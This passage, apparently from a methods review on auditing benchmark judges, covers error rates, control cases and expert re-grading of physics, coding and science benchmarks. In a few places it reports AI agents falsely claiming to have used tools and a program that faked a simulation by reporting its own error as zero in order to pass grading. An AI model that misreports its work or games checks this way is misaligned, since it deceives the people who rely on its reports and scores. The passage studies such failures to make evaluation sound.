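Both error rates matter because many repairs simply make a judge more lenient or more strict. Take the judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, on a benchmark where 10% of responses are correct. It gives an expected score of 17%. A more generous prompt raises its sensitivity to 0.95 but lowers its specificity to 0.80. The expected score becomes

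0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.275

The judge now rejects far fewer correct answers, and Youden's J has risen from 0.70 to 0.75, so the judge preserves the gaps between systems slightly better. But the score has moved further from the true value of 10%. A team that suspected its judge of being too harsh might take the higher score as proof that the repair worked.

The old and new judges should grade the same fresh responses, because this gives a more precise comparison than using two separate samples. Suppose that, out of 100 correct responses, the new judge accepts 14 that the old one rejected but rejects 4 that the old one accepted. Sensitivity has risen by 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 18. The team needs the same comparison on incorrect responses to find out whether the repair also made the judge accept more of them.

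Some of those responses should come from systems that played no part in the repair, including stronger ones if possible. A checker adjusted to the answer formats of last year's systems may reject this year's formats, and a judge that could spot weak systems' mistakes may miss the subtler mistakes of strong ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the outputs of the system being graded and reporting them with the checker's version and settings. They also recommend reporting how often the judge returns no valid verdict. If the scoring program counts those cases as wrong answers, a judge that often fails to return one will lower every system's score, even if every verdict it returns is right.

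## Which known answers expose a broken judge?

Estimates of sensitivity and specificity need expert labels on responses that systems produced. A control case needs no new labels, because whoever writes it already knows the right verdict. A *positive control* is a response that the judge should accept, such as "12" or "24/2" when the reference answer is 12. A *negative control* is one that it should reject, such as "13" or an empty response. A team can run both kinds before testing any system on the benchmark.

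Testing a judge only on positive controls, answers known to be correct, can miss a complete grading failure. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a judge model that wrote CORRECT or INCORRECT and a program that searched its output for the string "CORRECT". Since INCORRECT contains that string, the program read every rejection as an acceptance, and a very small model appeared to get 100% on trivia questions. The bug would have gone unnoticed on any number of positive controls but shown up on a single answer known to be wrong.

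| Control | What a wrong verdict suggests | What a right verdict leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | The judge rejects correct work on this item, or nobody can complete the task as set | Whether the reference is right, and whether other correct answers pass |
| Equivalent rewriting | Low sensitivity to answers in that form | Sensitivity to forms that nobody thought to test |
| Empty answer | Low specificity: a system can score by doing nothing | Whether the judge catches plausible mistakes |
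| Near miss | Low specificity for small errors | Specificity for other kinds of error |
| Partial work | The judge doesn't check the missing parts | Whether it catches work that is complete but wrong |
| Answer to a different item | The judge doesn't check what this item asks for | Whether it catches mistakes in relevant answers |

### Reference solutions

A reference solution should pass its own tests, but some don't. *Veritas* (2026) ran the reference scripts for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In its environment, 22 of the 66 scripts failed their tests and another 10 produced no verdict. A system that did exactly what the reference does would fail those 22 tasks too. The fault may lie in the environment rather than the benchmark's tests, but either way a low score obtained there would be misleading.

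A checker that accepts the reference answer gives weaker evidence than one that rejects it. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests each of its scorers against a reference solution and notes that agreement establishes internal consistency. If the reference is wrong, a checker that compares responses with it will accept the wrong answer. Running the reference answers for the *Humanity's Last Exam* physics questions through the checker would therefore not have found the 16 bad ones.

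### Rewritings that keep the meaning

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested mathematics checkers by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't alter their value, such as adding a full stop or writing 1/3 as 12/36. If a checker accepts the original form but rejects the new one, the rejection must be an error, so no expert has to rule on it. Xin applied 43 kinds of change, including some meant to make the answer wrong, to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Whether a checker should handle units or a boxed answer depends on its design, so Xin reported those cases separately rather than as errors.

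This is the audit in which acceptance of equivalent answers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The rates for each kind of rewriting show where the checkers fail:

| Rewriting | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|
| Whitespace and punctuation | 50.0% by Math-Verify in plain-expression mode, 37.2% by Math-Verify in its default LaTeX mode, 4.4% by DeepSeek-Math's string matcher |
| Math-mode markers | 48.8% by Math-Verify in plain mode, 2.1% by the string matcher |
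| Set notation | 37.5% by Math-Verify in LaTeX mode |
| Square roots | 35.1% by the string matcher, 0.2% by Math-Verify in LaTeX mode |
| Fractions and decimals | 25.4% by the string matcher, 19.1% by Math-Verify in plain mode |
| Unreduced fractions | 0.0% by Math-Verify in LaTeX mode |

The fourth checker tries an exact match, then a numerical one, then an algebraic one. It crashed or otherwise gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers, including every set and every unreduced fraction, and judged the rest correctly. Missing verdicts can lower a system's score as much as rejections do, but they need a different fix because the fault is in reading the answer rather than comparing it.

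A judge's rejection rate on controls can differ from its false-rejection rate on a benchmark. Half of the equivalent answers given to Math-Verify in LaTeX mode had changes to whitespace or punctuation. It rejected only about 3% of all the other rewritings combined. If 5% of a system's correct answers had the troublesome punctuation and the judge rejected 37.2% of those, the system would lose credit for about 2% of its correct answers. To estimate the loss, a team has to count how often each form appears in real responses.

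### Empty answers and near misses

An empty response should score zero. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, and 6% on its retail tasks. In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a flight, and the agent should refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. The judge compares the final database with the expected one, and neither contains a refund, so an agent can pass without looking up the ticket.

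A judge that passes empty runs may still catch subtle errors. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the τ-bench scorer rejected an otherwise successful run with one corrupted database entry. It also rejected a run with a wrong answer string, but it passed an empty run on 5 of 115 retail tasks. A do-nothing agent passes none of the 397 tasks in *MultiVerse* (2026), but some of the benchmark's checks reject wording that means the same as the expected text.

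An agent can also claim success without doing the work. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tests for this with a control in which the agent states the required outputs but never makes the required changes. Shanto and Ramanan (2026), in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, found seven real replies in which a model claimed to have downloaded a file or resubmitted a job without calling any tool. Their task-completion check, which looked for expected keywords, passed five of them.

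Judge models can do very well on simple controls. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b grade 473 constructed answers to science and mathematics questions, including exact, reworded, wrong, off-by-one and empty ones. Its only errors were to accept three of the 100 empty answers. They then looked at 105 answers their system had produced for the science questions. A simple rule could match 72 of these to one of the options, and the judge agreed with the rule every time. The other 33 were free-form answers that the rule could not match, and the judge's success on the constructed cases is little evidence of how well it graded those.

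Near misses test whether the judge compares answers closely enough. Xin changed whole-number answers by one. Three of the four checkers rejected all the changed answers. The fourth rejected all of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. It accepted 16.0% of the changed answers overall, but that rate depends entirely on how many of the reference answers were 10,000 or more. The fault would not affect results on a benchmark with only small answers.

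A response that someone altered to be wrong may still be right. In *Veritas*, the official Terminal-Bench tests accepted 44 of 133 altered reference solutions. Inspection showed that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement of their task and 10 were wrong. If all 89 rejected versions were wrong, the false-acceptance rate was 10 out of 99, or about 10%, rather than the 33% obtained by counting every altered version as wrong.

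Near misses should also include several kinds of error. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors in chains of reasoning to see which ones the judge model o4-mini caught. The errors it caught were more often in steps with concrete mathematics, such as fractions and roots, while those it missed were more often in steps worded as procedure ("let", "substitute", "cancel"). A team that creates errors only by changing numbers would overestimate how well such a judge checks an argument.

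Finally, the altered text has to reach the judge. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) changed the format of benchmark questions to see whether scores stayed stable. The program stored one of the changes in a field that the new scorer never read, so for two benchmarks every supposedly changed prompt was identical to the original. The same bug in a set of controls would make every rewriting appear to pass and every near miss appear to fool the judge. Saving the exact text the judge receives makes the bug easy to detect.

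### Half-finished and unrelated work

In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) ran three negative controls on two judges of code changes. Developers had written the changes with an AI assistant for a company's internal projects. One judge used a language model to check about ten conditions per change, such as whether a clean-up program counts a failed read separately from a failed delete. The other ran tests based on commands from the developer's session. For each task, both judges also received the change with about half its edits removed, the code from before the change, and the code from a different task.

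| Code given to the judges | Passed the condition checks | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% |
| About half of the edits removed | 47.0% | 42.4% |
| Before the change | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| From a different task | 1.4% | 51.4% |

The tests passed more than half the time on code that contained none of the required work. Many of them only checked that the project could be built, which is also true of unrelated code. The condition checks rejected nearly all of that code and would have looked almost perfect if only those two controls had been run, but they accepted 47% of the incomplete changes. Some of the removed edits may not have affected the required behaviour, so the true false-acceptance rate could be lower. Still, this control is probably the closest to a real benchmark, where an agent that fails a task has often done part of it.

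The 100% in the first row results from how the changes were selected, so it doesn't measure sensitivity. Paltenghi and Chandra began with 122 changes that the company had already accepted and that had passed its own automated tests. Technical failures in the grading set-up ruled out 41, and both judges returned a verdict on the other 81. The researchers kept only the 72 of those 81 (89%) that passed both judges. The other nine failed at least one judge, mostly because software was missing from the test environment or the program had extracted the tests badly.

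### Defects first blamed on the systems

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 grading defects that the researchers found while building a benchmark for coding agents. The agents revive scientific software that no longer runs, or write engineering and business programs from a specification, and hidden tests grade the results. Of the 28 defects, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model for 27 of the 28.

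These counts include only the defects that were found, so they don't measure how often the judges erred. They may also understate false acceptances, because people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass. But they show how easily a team can mistake a judge's error for a system's, even when the judge is a set of executable tests rather than a language model.

The team ran its reference implementations through the tests as positive controls. This couldn't catch every error, because on some tasks the same implementation had generated the expected answers. One reference program passed despite a timing error that contradicted the specification's worked example. To fix this, the team worked out some expected results by hand.

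In a second check, the researchers solved each case by the method the specification told agents to use, then measured the result's accuracy. In four places, the method did not meet the required tolerance, so an agent that followed the instructions perfectly would have failed, and the benchmark would have looked harder than it was. The researchers also deleted one case because they could not show that its threshold was achievable.

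The false acceptances needed different controls. One defect was a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of cases, so a circuit-design program could get 12 of 13 designs right and still score full marks despite a proven error in the last. The other defect was in a fluid-simulation task, where an agent had written a 134-line program that did no simulation. The program copied the formulas printed in the specification and reported its own error as zero. After the researchers renamed one output field, it passed every check because the judge relied on the reported error instead of recalculating it.

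### When systems fail in the same way

A team can find some warning signs in runs it already has. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken. This is a rule of thumb for agent tasks, and on a benchmark of research-level questions, many such items may just be hard. The failed responses are more informative. If several systems give the same "wrong" answer, they may all have found a correct answer that the judge rejects.

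Liu and colleagues investigated three discrepancies for this reason. In one, three models produced foreign-currency figures that were identical to the last bit but differed from the reference, which used a scale factor that the specification did not define. The timing error was also found this way, when three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference.

The obvious objection is that systems can share a real mistake. They learn from similar data and may fall for the same trap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option far more often than chance would predict. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question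 picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (Some of that agreement could itself come from errors in the answer key, since models that knew the law would then agree on an option marked wrong.)

When models agree on an answer that the judge rejects, their agreement is stronger evidence against the judge if they are unlikely to match by chance. If a question has three wrong options, two models that each guess wrong will pick the same one a third of the time, whereas two long logs will almost never match by accident. But models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Many people given the SAT's rolling-circle problem would divide one circumference by the other and answer 3, which is wrong. In *AfterVibe*, when two independent attempts to write code from the same description both failed, the programs were nearly as similar as pairs that both succeeded. Paltenghi and Chandra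 attribute this to gaps in the description, which led the agents to the same wrong solution.

Someone therefore has to work out the answer from the item's instructions, without looking at the reference. If the shared answer follows from a reasonable reading, the item or the judge needs repair. If it breaks a stated requirement, the systems made the same mistake. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the answers repaired a self-crossing polygon before measuring it, but the grading program did not. The benchmark was inconsistent, but it would have been wrong to replace the reference with the majority's answer.

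### Reading a low score from the controls

Suppose a system scores 20% on a benchmark, and the team wants to know whether the judge is too harsh. The team gives the judge 50 positive controls, each from a different item. Some are reference answers and some are rewritings, and the judge accepts them all. It rejects every empty answer and every answer to a different item, but it accepts 20 of 60 near misses.

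This judge is faulty because it accepts near misses, but that can only raise a score, so it can't explain the low one. If the judge accepts every correct answer, the system's true accuracy θ is at most 20%. Accepting all 50 correct controls doesn't prove perfect sensitivity, but it puts sensitivity above about 0.94 with 95% confidence for answers like the controls. That raises the limit on θ only to 0.20 / 0.94, or about 21%.

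The true accuracy is probably lower than the score. If 30% of the system's wrong answers are near misses, and the judge accepts a third of those and no others, it accepts 10% of all wrong answers. With perfect sensitivity, the pass-rate formula gives

0.20 = θ + 0.10 × (1 − θ)

so θ is about 0.11. Repairing the judge would lower the score from 20% to 11%. The team can't simply put the one-third rate into the formula, because that would assume that every wrong answer is a near miss. In that case, even a system with no correct answers would score 33%.

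All of this depends on the controls resembling the system's real answers. If many of the system's correct answers take forms that the team never tested, and the judge accepts only half of the system's correct answers overall, θ could be as high as 40%. The reference answers could also be wrong, in which case controls built from them pass while correct responses fail. To check for both problems, an expert needs to read a sample of the rejected responses.

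## What did experts find when they re-graded benchmarks on which models scored low?

Control cases show how a judge treats answers prepared in advance, but an expert has to read a system's own answers to learn why they failed. Several teams have done this for well-known benchmarks, and all of them found correct answers that the benchmark had marked wrong. The share of a low score that these errors explain varies widely, and some audit methods exaggerate it.

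### Deciding who is at fault

In the most detailed audit, a Yale-led team (Ansari and colleagues) had physicists review six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, take questions from existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level physics). The audit covered only text questions with a definite final answer.

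Reviewers checked each case in a fixed order:

1. Is the problem well posed? If its conditions conflict, or the answer depends on an assumption that a reader can't infer, the case is an item defect.
2. Is the reference answer right? If not, the case is also an item defect.
3. Is the system's response right, allowing for equivalent forms and other reasonable conventions? If it is, the judge made the error. If it isn't, the system did.

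The order matters because each case gets only one label. When a question lacks a necessary assumption, the reviewer records an item defect even if the system also made a mistake, so the label doesn't mean that the system's answer was correct. Ansari and colleagues say the answer was correct in many cases, but they give no count.

For the first three benchmarks and HLE-Physics, the reviewers saw only questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on the other two. This left 250 of 502 questions. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the reviewers examined every question they had the expertise for, whether or not the model had passed it.

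| Benchmark | Total | System errors | Judge errors | Item defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| All | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

The bottom row combines rejected responses, which make up every case in the first four rows, with flawed questions from the CritPt and CMT-Benchmark rows. The system may have passed some of those flawed questions, which are counted as item defects. Judge errors in these two rows are unknown because the team had no original verdicts on individual questions. The first four rows alone give a cleaner result, with 238 of 250 rejections (95%) not classed as system errors.

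Physics PhD students reviewed those 250 cases. Two of them labelled each of 196 questions and agreed on 140 (71%), and a third review settled the rest. Of the 56 disagreements, 34 were about whether the item or the judge was at fault, and 22 were about whether the system was. Even if the third review had found the system at fault in all 22, at most 34 of the 250 cases (14%) would have been system errors. The finding that most rejections were not the system's fault is therefore more secure than the split between items and judges. However, the reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which could have led both to the same wrong label.

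The main source of error on HLE-Physics was the questions and their reference answers. One question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between a pair of stars. The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the right answer, 2 − √2, and the judge marked it wrong. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based checkers, most of the errors came from the judge.

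### A correct rope tension that scored zero

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls sit on a smooth surface, touching each other, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball of the same weight P rests on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron. Its sloping edges make an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3) and whose sine is 1/√3. Three contact forces N hold up the top ball, so 3N√(2/3) = P, which gives N = P/√6. Each contact force pushes a lower ball outward with a horizontal force of N/√3 = P/(3√2). The two straight stretches of rope that meet at a ball form an angle of 60° and together pull it inward with a force of √3·T. Setting the two forces equal gives

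T = P/(3√6)

GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6·P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6 gives √6·P/18, and both are about 0.136P. PHYBench's checker can give partial credit to an answer close to the reference, but it gave this one zero. Putting P = 1 into both expressions would have shown that they match.

The marking lowered some systems' scores more than others. Before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% on PHYBench, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. After Ansari and colleagues removed the 13 flawed questions and replaced the checker with a judge model, all three scored between 87.6% and 90.2%, with GPT-5.6-Sol highest. Most of the original 20-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol had come from the benchmark, perhaps because the systems write their formulas differently.

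### CritPt: the same questions with new marking

CritPt comes closest to separating the judge from the items, because the team scored GPT-5.6-Sol on it both before and after repairing the questions.

| Questions | Wording | Marking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 | Original | CritPt's own grading server | 32.3% |
| 56 that experts reviewed | Original | New reference answers and a judge model | 82.6% |
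| 54 that experts kept | 19 questions repaired | New reference answers and a judge model | 87.5% |

CritPt's official reference answers are not public, so the reviewers solved the problems themselves. They found defects in 21 of the 56 questions, repaired 19 and dropped two. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without defining its spin operators. Physicists use two definitions, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The reviewers repaired the question by writing out the full formula for the energy.

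These repairs changed the score very little. On average, the judge accepted answers to 46.25 of the 56 questions before the repairs and 47.25 of the remaining 54 afterwards, so part of the rise from 82.6% to 87.5% comes from having two fewer questions. The system had usually found the answer the experts wanted even when the wording was flawed.

The rise from 32.3% to 82.6% is much larger, but new marking isn't the only difference between the two scores:

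- **The questions differ.** The experts could review only 56 of the 70, and the other 14 may be harder. But 32.3% of 70 is about 22.6 questions. Even if the system's successes had all been among the 56, its score on them would have been only 40%, so the choice of questions explains at most 8 points.
- **The tools differ.** Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol in a coding agent with tools. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, the leaderboard that supplied the 32.3%, runs systems without an agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a useful check because it had no tools in the audit either. Its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% with the new marking and repaired questions.
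- **The new reference answers may contain errors.** One reviewer handled each question and could use AI tools. If the reviewer's tool and the system made the same mistake, the judge would accept a wrong answer.
- **The new judge may be more lenient.** The team doesn't give its sensitivity or specificity.

The reference answers and the judge also changed at the same time, so the comparison can't show whether the old reference answers were wrong or the grading server rejected answers that matched them.

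Other evidence also suggests that the original scores were too low. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% after the corrections. The CritPt team has also released a revised version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a harder subset of the revised version, which leaves out 30 of the 70 questions because each of seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. Those models must therefore each score at least 43% on the full revised version, while the best score on the original is 35.7%. Here too, part of the difference may come from tools, since systems can run code on the revised version.

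### Software tests that ask for more than the task

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. The system being tested sees the report and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. Three software engineers had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

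They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not specify. In one of these, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem report, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked features that were missing from the description. For example, one task described only one of three bugs that the original programmer had fixed together, but its tests covered all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

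About 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. If no system could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. This limit may be one reason the best systems had improved only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its reasoning. OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Memorisation can therefore raise scores on the same tasks where faulty tests lower them, so the reported score could be too high or too low.

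OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter selected 286 tasks for closer inspection. After AI agents examined these in detail, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286, forming an opinion from the description, tests and reference fix before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). Their categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

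The estimate could be too low because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the five engineers agreed.

Broken tasks don't always make a score too low, because systems can pass many of them. The best system scored 80.3%, so it failed about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks on the agents' list, or 105 of the 249 on the engineers' list. One reason is that some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the engineers' most common label, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

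### One benchmark that stayed hard and one that didn't

*Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions in many subjects. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse announced that about 30% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate and reports a check of the whole benchmark. Experts confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Some corrections don't affect scores because they changed only the worked solutions, which the judge doesn't use.

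The systems gained about 8 to 12 percentage points on the text-only questions overall, and 30 to 40 points on those where the question itself or its reference answer had changed. These gains imply that about a quarter of the questions had changed in this way. GPT-5.2's score, for example, rose from 33.4% to 43.3% overall and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the changed questions.

Even after the corrections, the best system scored only 48.2%. Defects that the experts could repair explained a minority of the marks that models of early 2026 lost. Some of the unsettled questions may also be defective, so the true scores could be higher. But AI models suggested some of the repairs, which could have made the corrected answers too close to what models tend to say.

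The result was very different for SciCode, which asks systems to write scientific programs in several steps and counts a problem as solved only if every step passes its tests. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found 263 defects in the benchmark's 65 test problems. Of these, 192 could make the tests reject a correct solution, while only 8 made them too lenient. One test required an answer to match the reference to a relative precision of 10⁻¹⁵, which is finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can guarantee. One problem told systems to exclude the boundary of a filter, but the program that produced the reference answer had included it.

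The 192 defects affected just over half of the scored steps (155 of 287) but most of the problems that Hu and colleagues kept (58 of 64). After the corrections, the scores of twelve systems rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on steps, and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems.

To separate bad marking from bad instructions, Hu and colleagues ran the corrected tests on programs the systems had written for the original benchmark. GPT-5.5's old programs had passed 160 steps and now passed 200. The new programs it wrote from the corrected instructions passed 273. Better marking alone accounts for 40 of the 113 extra steps, or 35%. For three other systems, the share was between 20% and 27%. The rest of the gain comes from clearer instructions and chance differences between the two attempts.

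This test is more informative than the one on CritPt because the responses stayed the same. It also points to a different problem, which is that SciCode's programs had to follow many conventions that the instructions left out. On CritPt, flawed wording lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's score only slightly.

The added instructions could have made SciCode easier, though Hu and colleagues say they added only what a problem needed to have a definite answer. One expert audited each problem and a second checked the corrections, but all the reviewers were co-authors of the paper, and they report no figure for how well they agreed.

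Mathematics benchmarks have similar faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard questions that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted.

### What an audit of failures misses

An audit of only the rejected answers can only raise the score. The judge from earlier sections gave a score of 17% on 1,000 responses, of which only 100 were correct. If experts review all 830 rejections without error, they find the 20 correct answers among them and raise the score to 19%. That is further from the true 10% because the experts didn't review the 90 wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

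On four benchmarks in the physics audit, the team reviewed only the questions that the system failed, so nobody checked the 252 it passed. Results from CMT-Benchmark suggest that this may matter. Reviewers examined all 50 of its questions and found that 30 were defective and only 20 were sound. GPT-5.6-Sol had passed 36 of the 50 at least once before the audit, so at least 16 of the questions it passed were defective. Some of those defects may have been harmless, but in other cases the system may have received credit for agreeing with a wrong reference answer.

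The share of defects among failures is also a poor measure of how many questions are defective overall. On UGPhysics, item defects accounted for 18 of the 22 failures (82%) but only 18% of the questions tested. A better system makes fewer errors of its own, so defects account for a larger share of its failures.

Another difficulty is that removing questions can raise a model's score by itself. Ansari and colleagues dropped the defective questions from those same four benchmarks instead of repairing them. The table shows how high GPT-5.6-Sol's score could have risen from this alone if it had originally received no credit for any of the dropped questions.

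| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Highest score from dropping alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 30.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 17.6% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, dropping questions can explain only about 4 or 5 points of the rise, so nearly all of it must come from the new marking. On HLE-Physics, dropping questions could explain the whole rise, and the corrected score depends on whether the reviewers were right that 86 questions were defective. Two reviewers labelled 84 of the 98 rejected questions there, and for 13 of those, one blamed the question while the other blamed the system.

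The method also favours the system whose failures are used to choose the questions experts review. In the audit run, GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every question that was later dropped from HLE-Physics. A defective question that it passed and Claude Fable 5 failed would stay in the test. The two systems were almost level before the audit, at 47.3% and 47.0%, and 3 points apart afterwards, and part of that gap may come from how the questions were chosen.

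Experts can reduce these biases by reviewing a random sample of accepted answers alongside the rejected ones. They can choose questions without knowing which ones a system failed, and repair defective questions where possible instead of removing them. They can also run the old and new judges on the same responses, as Hu and colleagues did.

### What remains hard after the repairs

The repaired version of CritPt is still difficult for many systems. Ansari and colleagues tested six on it:

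| System | Original score | Corrected score | 37% of the corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 87.5% | 32.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.6% | 78.2% | 28.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% | 66.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 54.6% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 15.4% | 40.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4% | 28.2% | 10.4% |

The scores rose by 23 to 55 points, but the order of the systems did not change. The last column shows the average scores from a uniformly harsh judge, like the one in the first section, that accepts 37% of correct answers and no wrong ones. These are close to the original scores for most systems. The match doesn't prove that the original judge worked this way, because the questions and tools also changed.

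The corrected scores range from 28% to 87.5%, which is good evidence that the difficulty is real. When one system gets a question right, we know that the question has an answer and that the judge can recognise it. If a weaker system fails the same question, the question was probably too hard for it. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B had no tools and the other four systems did.

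GPT-5.6-Sol's remaining failures also have causes that an expert can identify. Across the six corrected benchmarks, it gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of 462 questions. Ansari and colleagues describe three common patterns:

- It answers a slightly different question. One problem asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are 48, 16 and 128. In all four attempts, the system found these numbers correctly but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128.
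- It overlooks a case that the question allows. In a problem about superconductivity, it ignored the possibility that electrons can't move between sites at all, in which case the material can't be a superconductor.
- It applies a correct result where it doesn't hold. In a problem about an exploding projectile, it used the centre of mass to relate the places where the fragments land. This works only if they land at the same time, which the question doesn't say.

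In each of these examples, the expert can point to the wrong step and explain why the question rules it out. When the judge or the reference answer is wrong, as with the rope tension, the expert finds no such step.

SciCode offers another way to check difficulty, because each step comes with optional background notes by an expert, and a team can see whether systems improve when given them. On the corrected benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 90.6% of the problems with the notes and 65.6% without them. Hu and colleagues examined 31 steps that at least two of three systems failed without the notes and passed with them. In one step, about an array of tiny particles held by light, each system derived a different formula for the energy. One left out the force of the light trap, another left out a shift in frequency, and the third counted the trap's stiffness twice. Once the systems had the notes, their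 programs passed the same tests, so a faulty test is unlikely to explain the failures.

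## Can a judge be assessed without expert labels?

Expert labels are expensive, and a team may have none for a new benchmark. But a judge can grade thousands of responses cheaply and repeatedly, so researchers look for signs of its quality in the verdicts themselves. They check whether the judge gives the same verdict when it grades a response again, calculate a reliability coefficient from the verdicts, or compare them with other judges' verdicts. These checks can reveal some faults, but a judge can pass all of them and still be wrong about many responses.

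### Stable judges can be wrong

The simplest check is to give a judge the same input several times and count how often the verdict changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used the judge's own majority verdict over 50 runs as its reference, rather than an expert label, and found that a team needs 11 runs on average to reproduce it with 95% probability. Suppose a judge accepts a particular correct answer in only 40% of runs. A single run is right 40% of the time, but the majority of 11 runs is right only 25% of the time, so repetition makes the judge more consistent but less accurate on that answer.

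Consistency also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of 11 essay-scoring judges, temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs. Lowering it to zero barely changed how harsh or lenient the judges were on average, so a team can make a harsh judge more consistent and still have one that is about as harsh.

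Two small models tested in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* show that a more consistent judge can agree less with human ratings. Over three runs, LLaMA-3-8B had an exact consistency of 97.3%, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. But on mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.03 for LLaMA's scores, compared with 0.51 for Qwen's.

### SAGE and logical consistency

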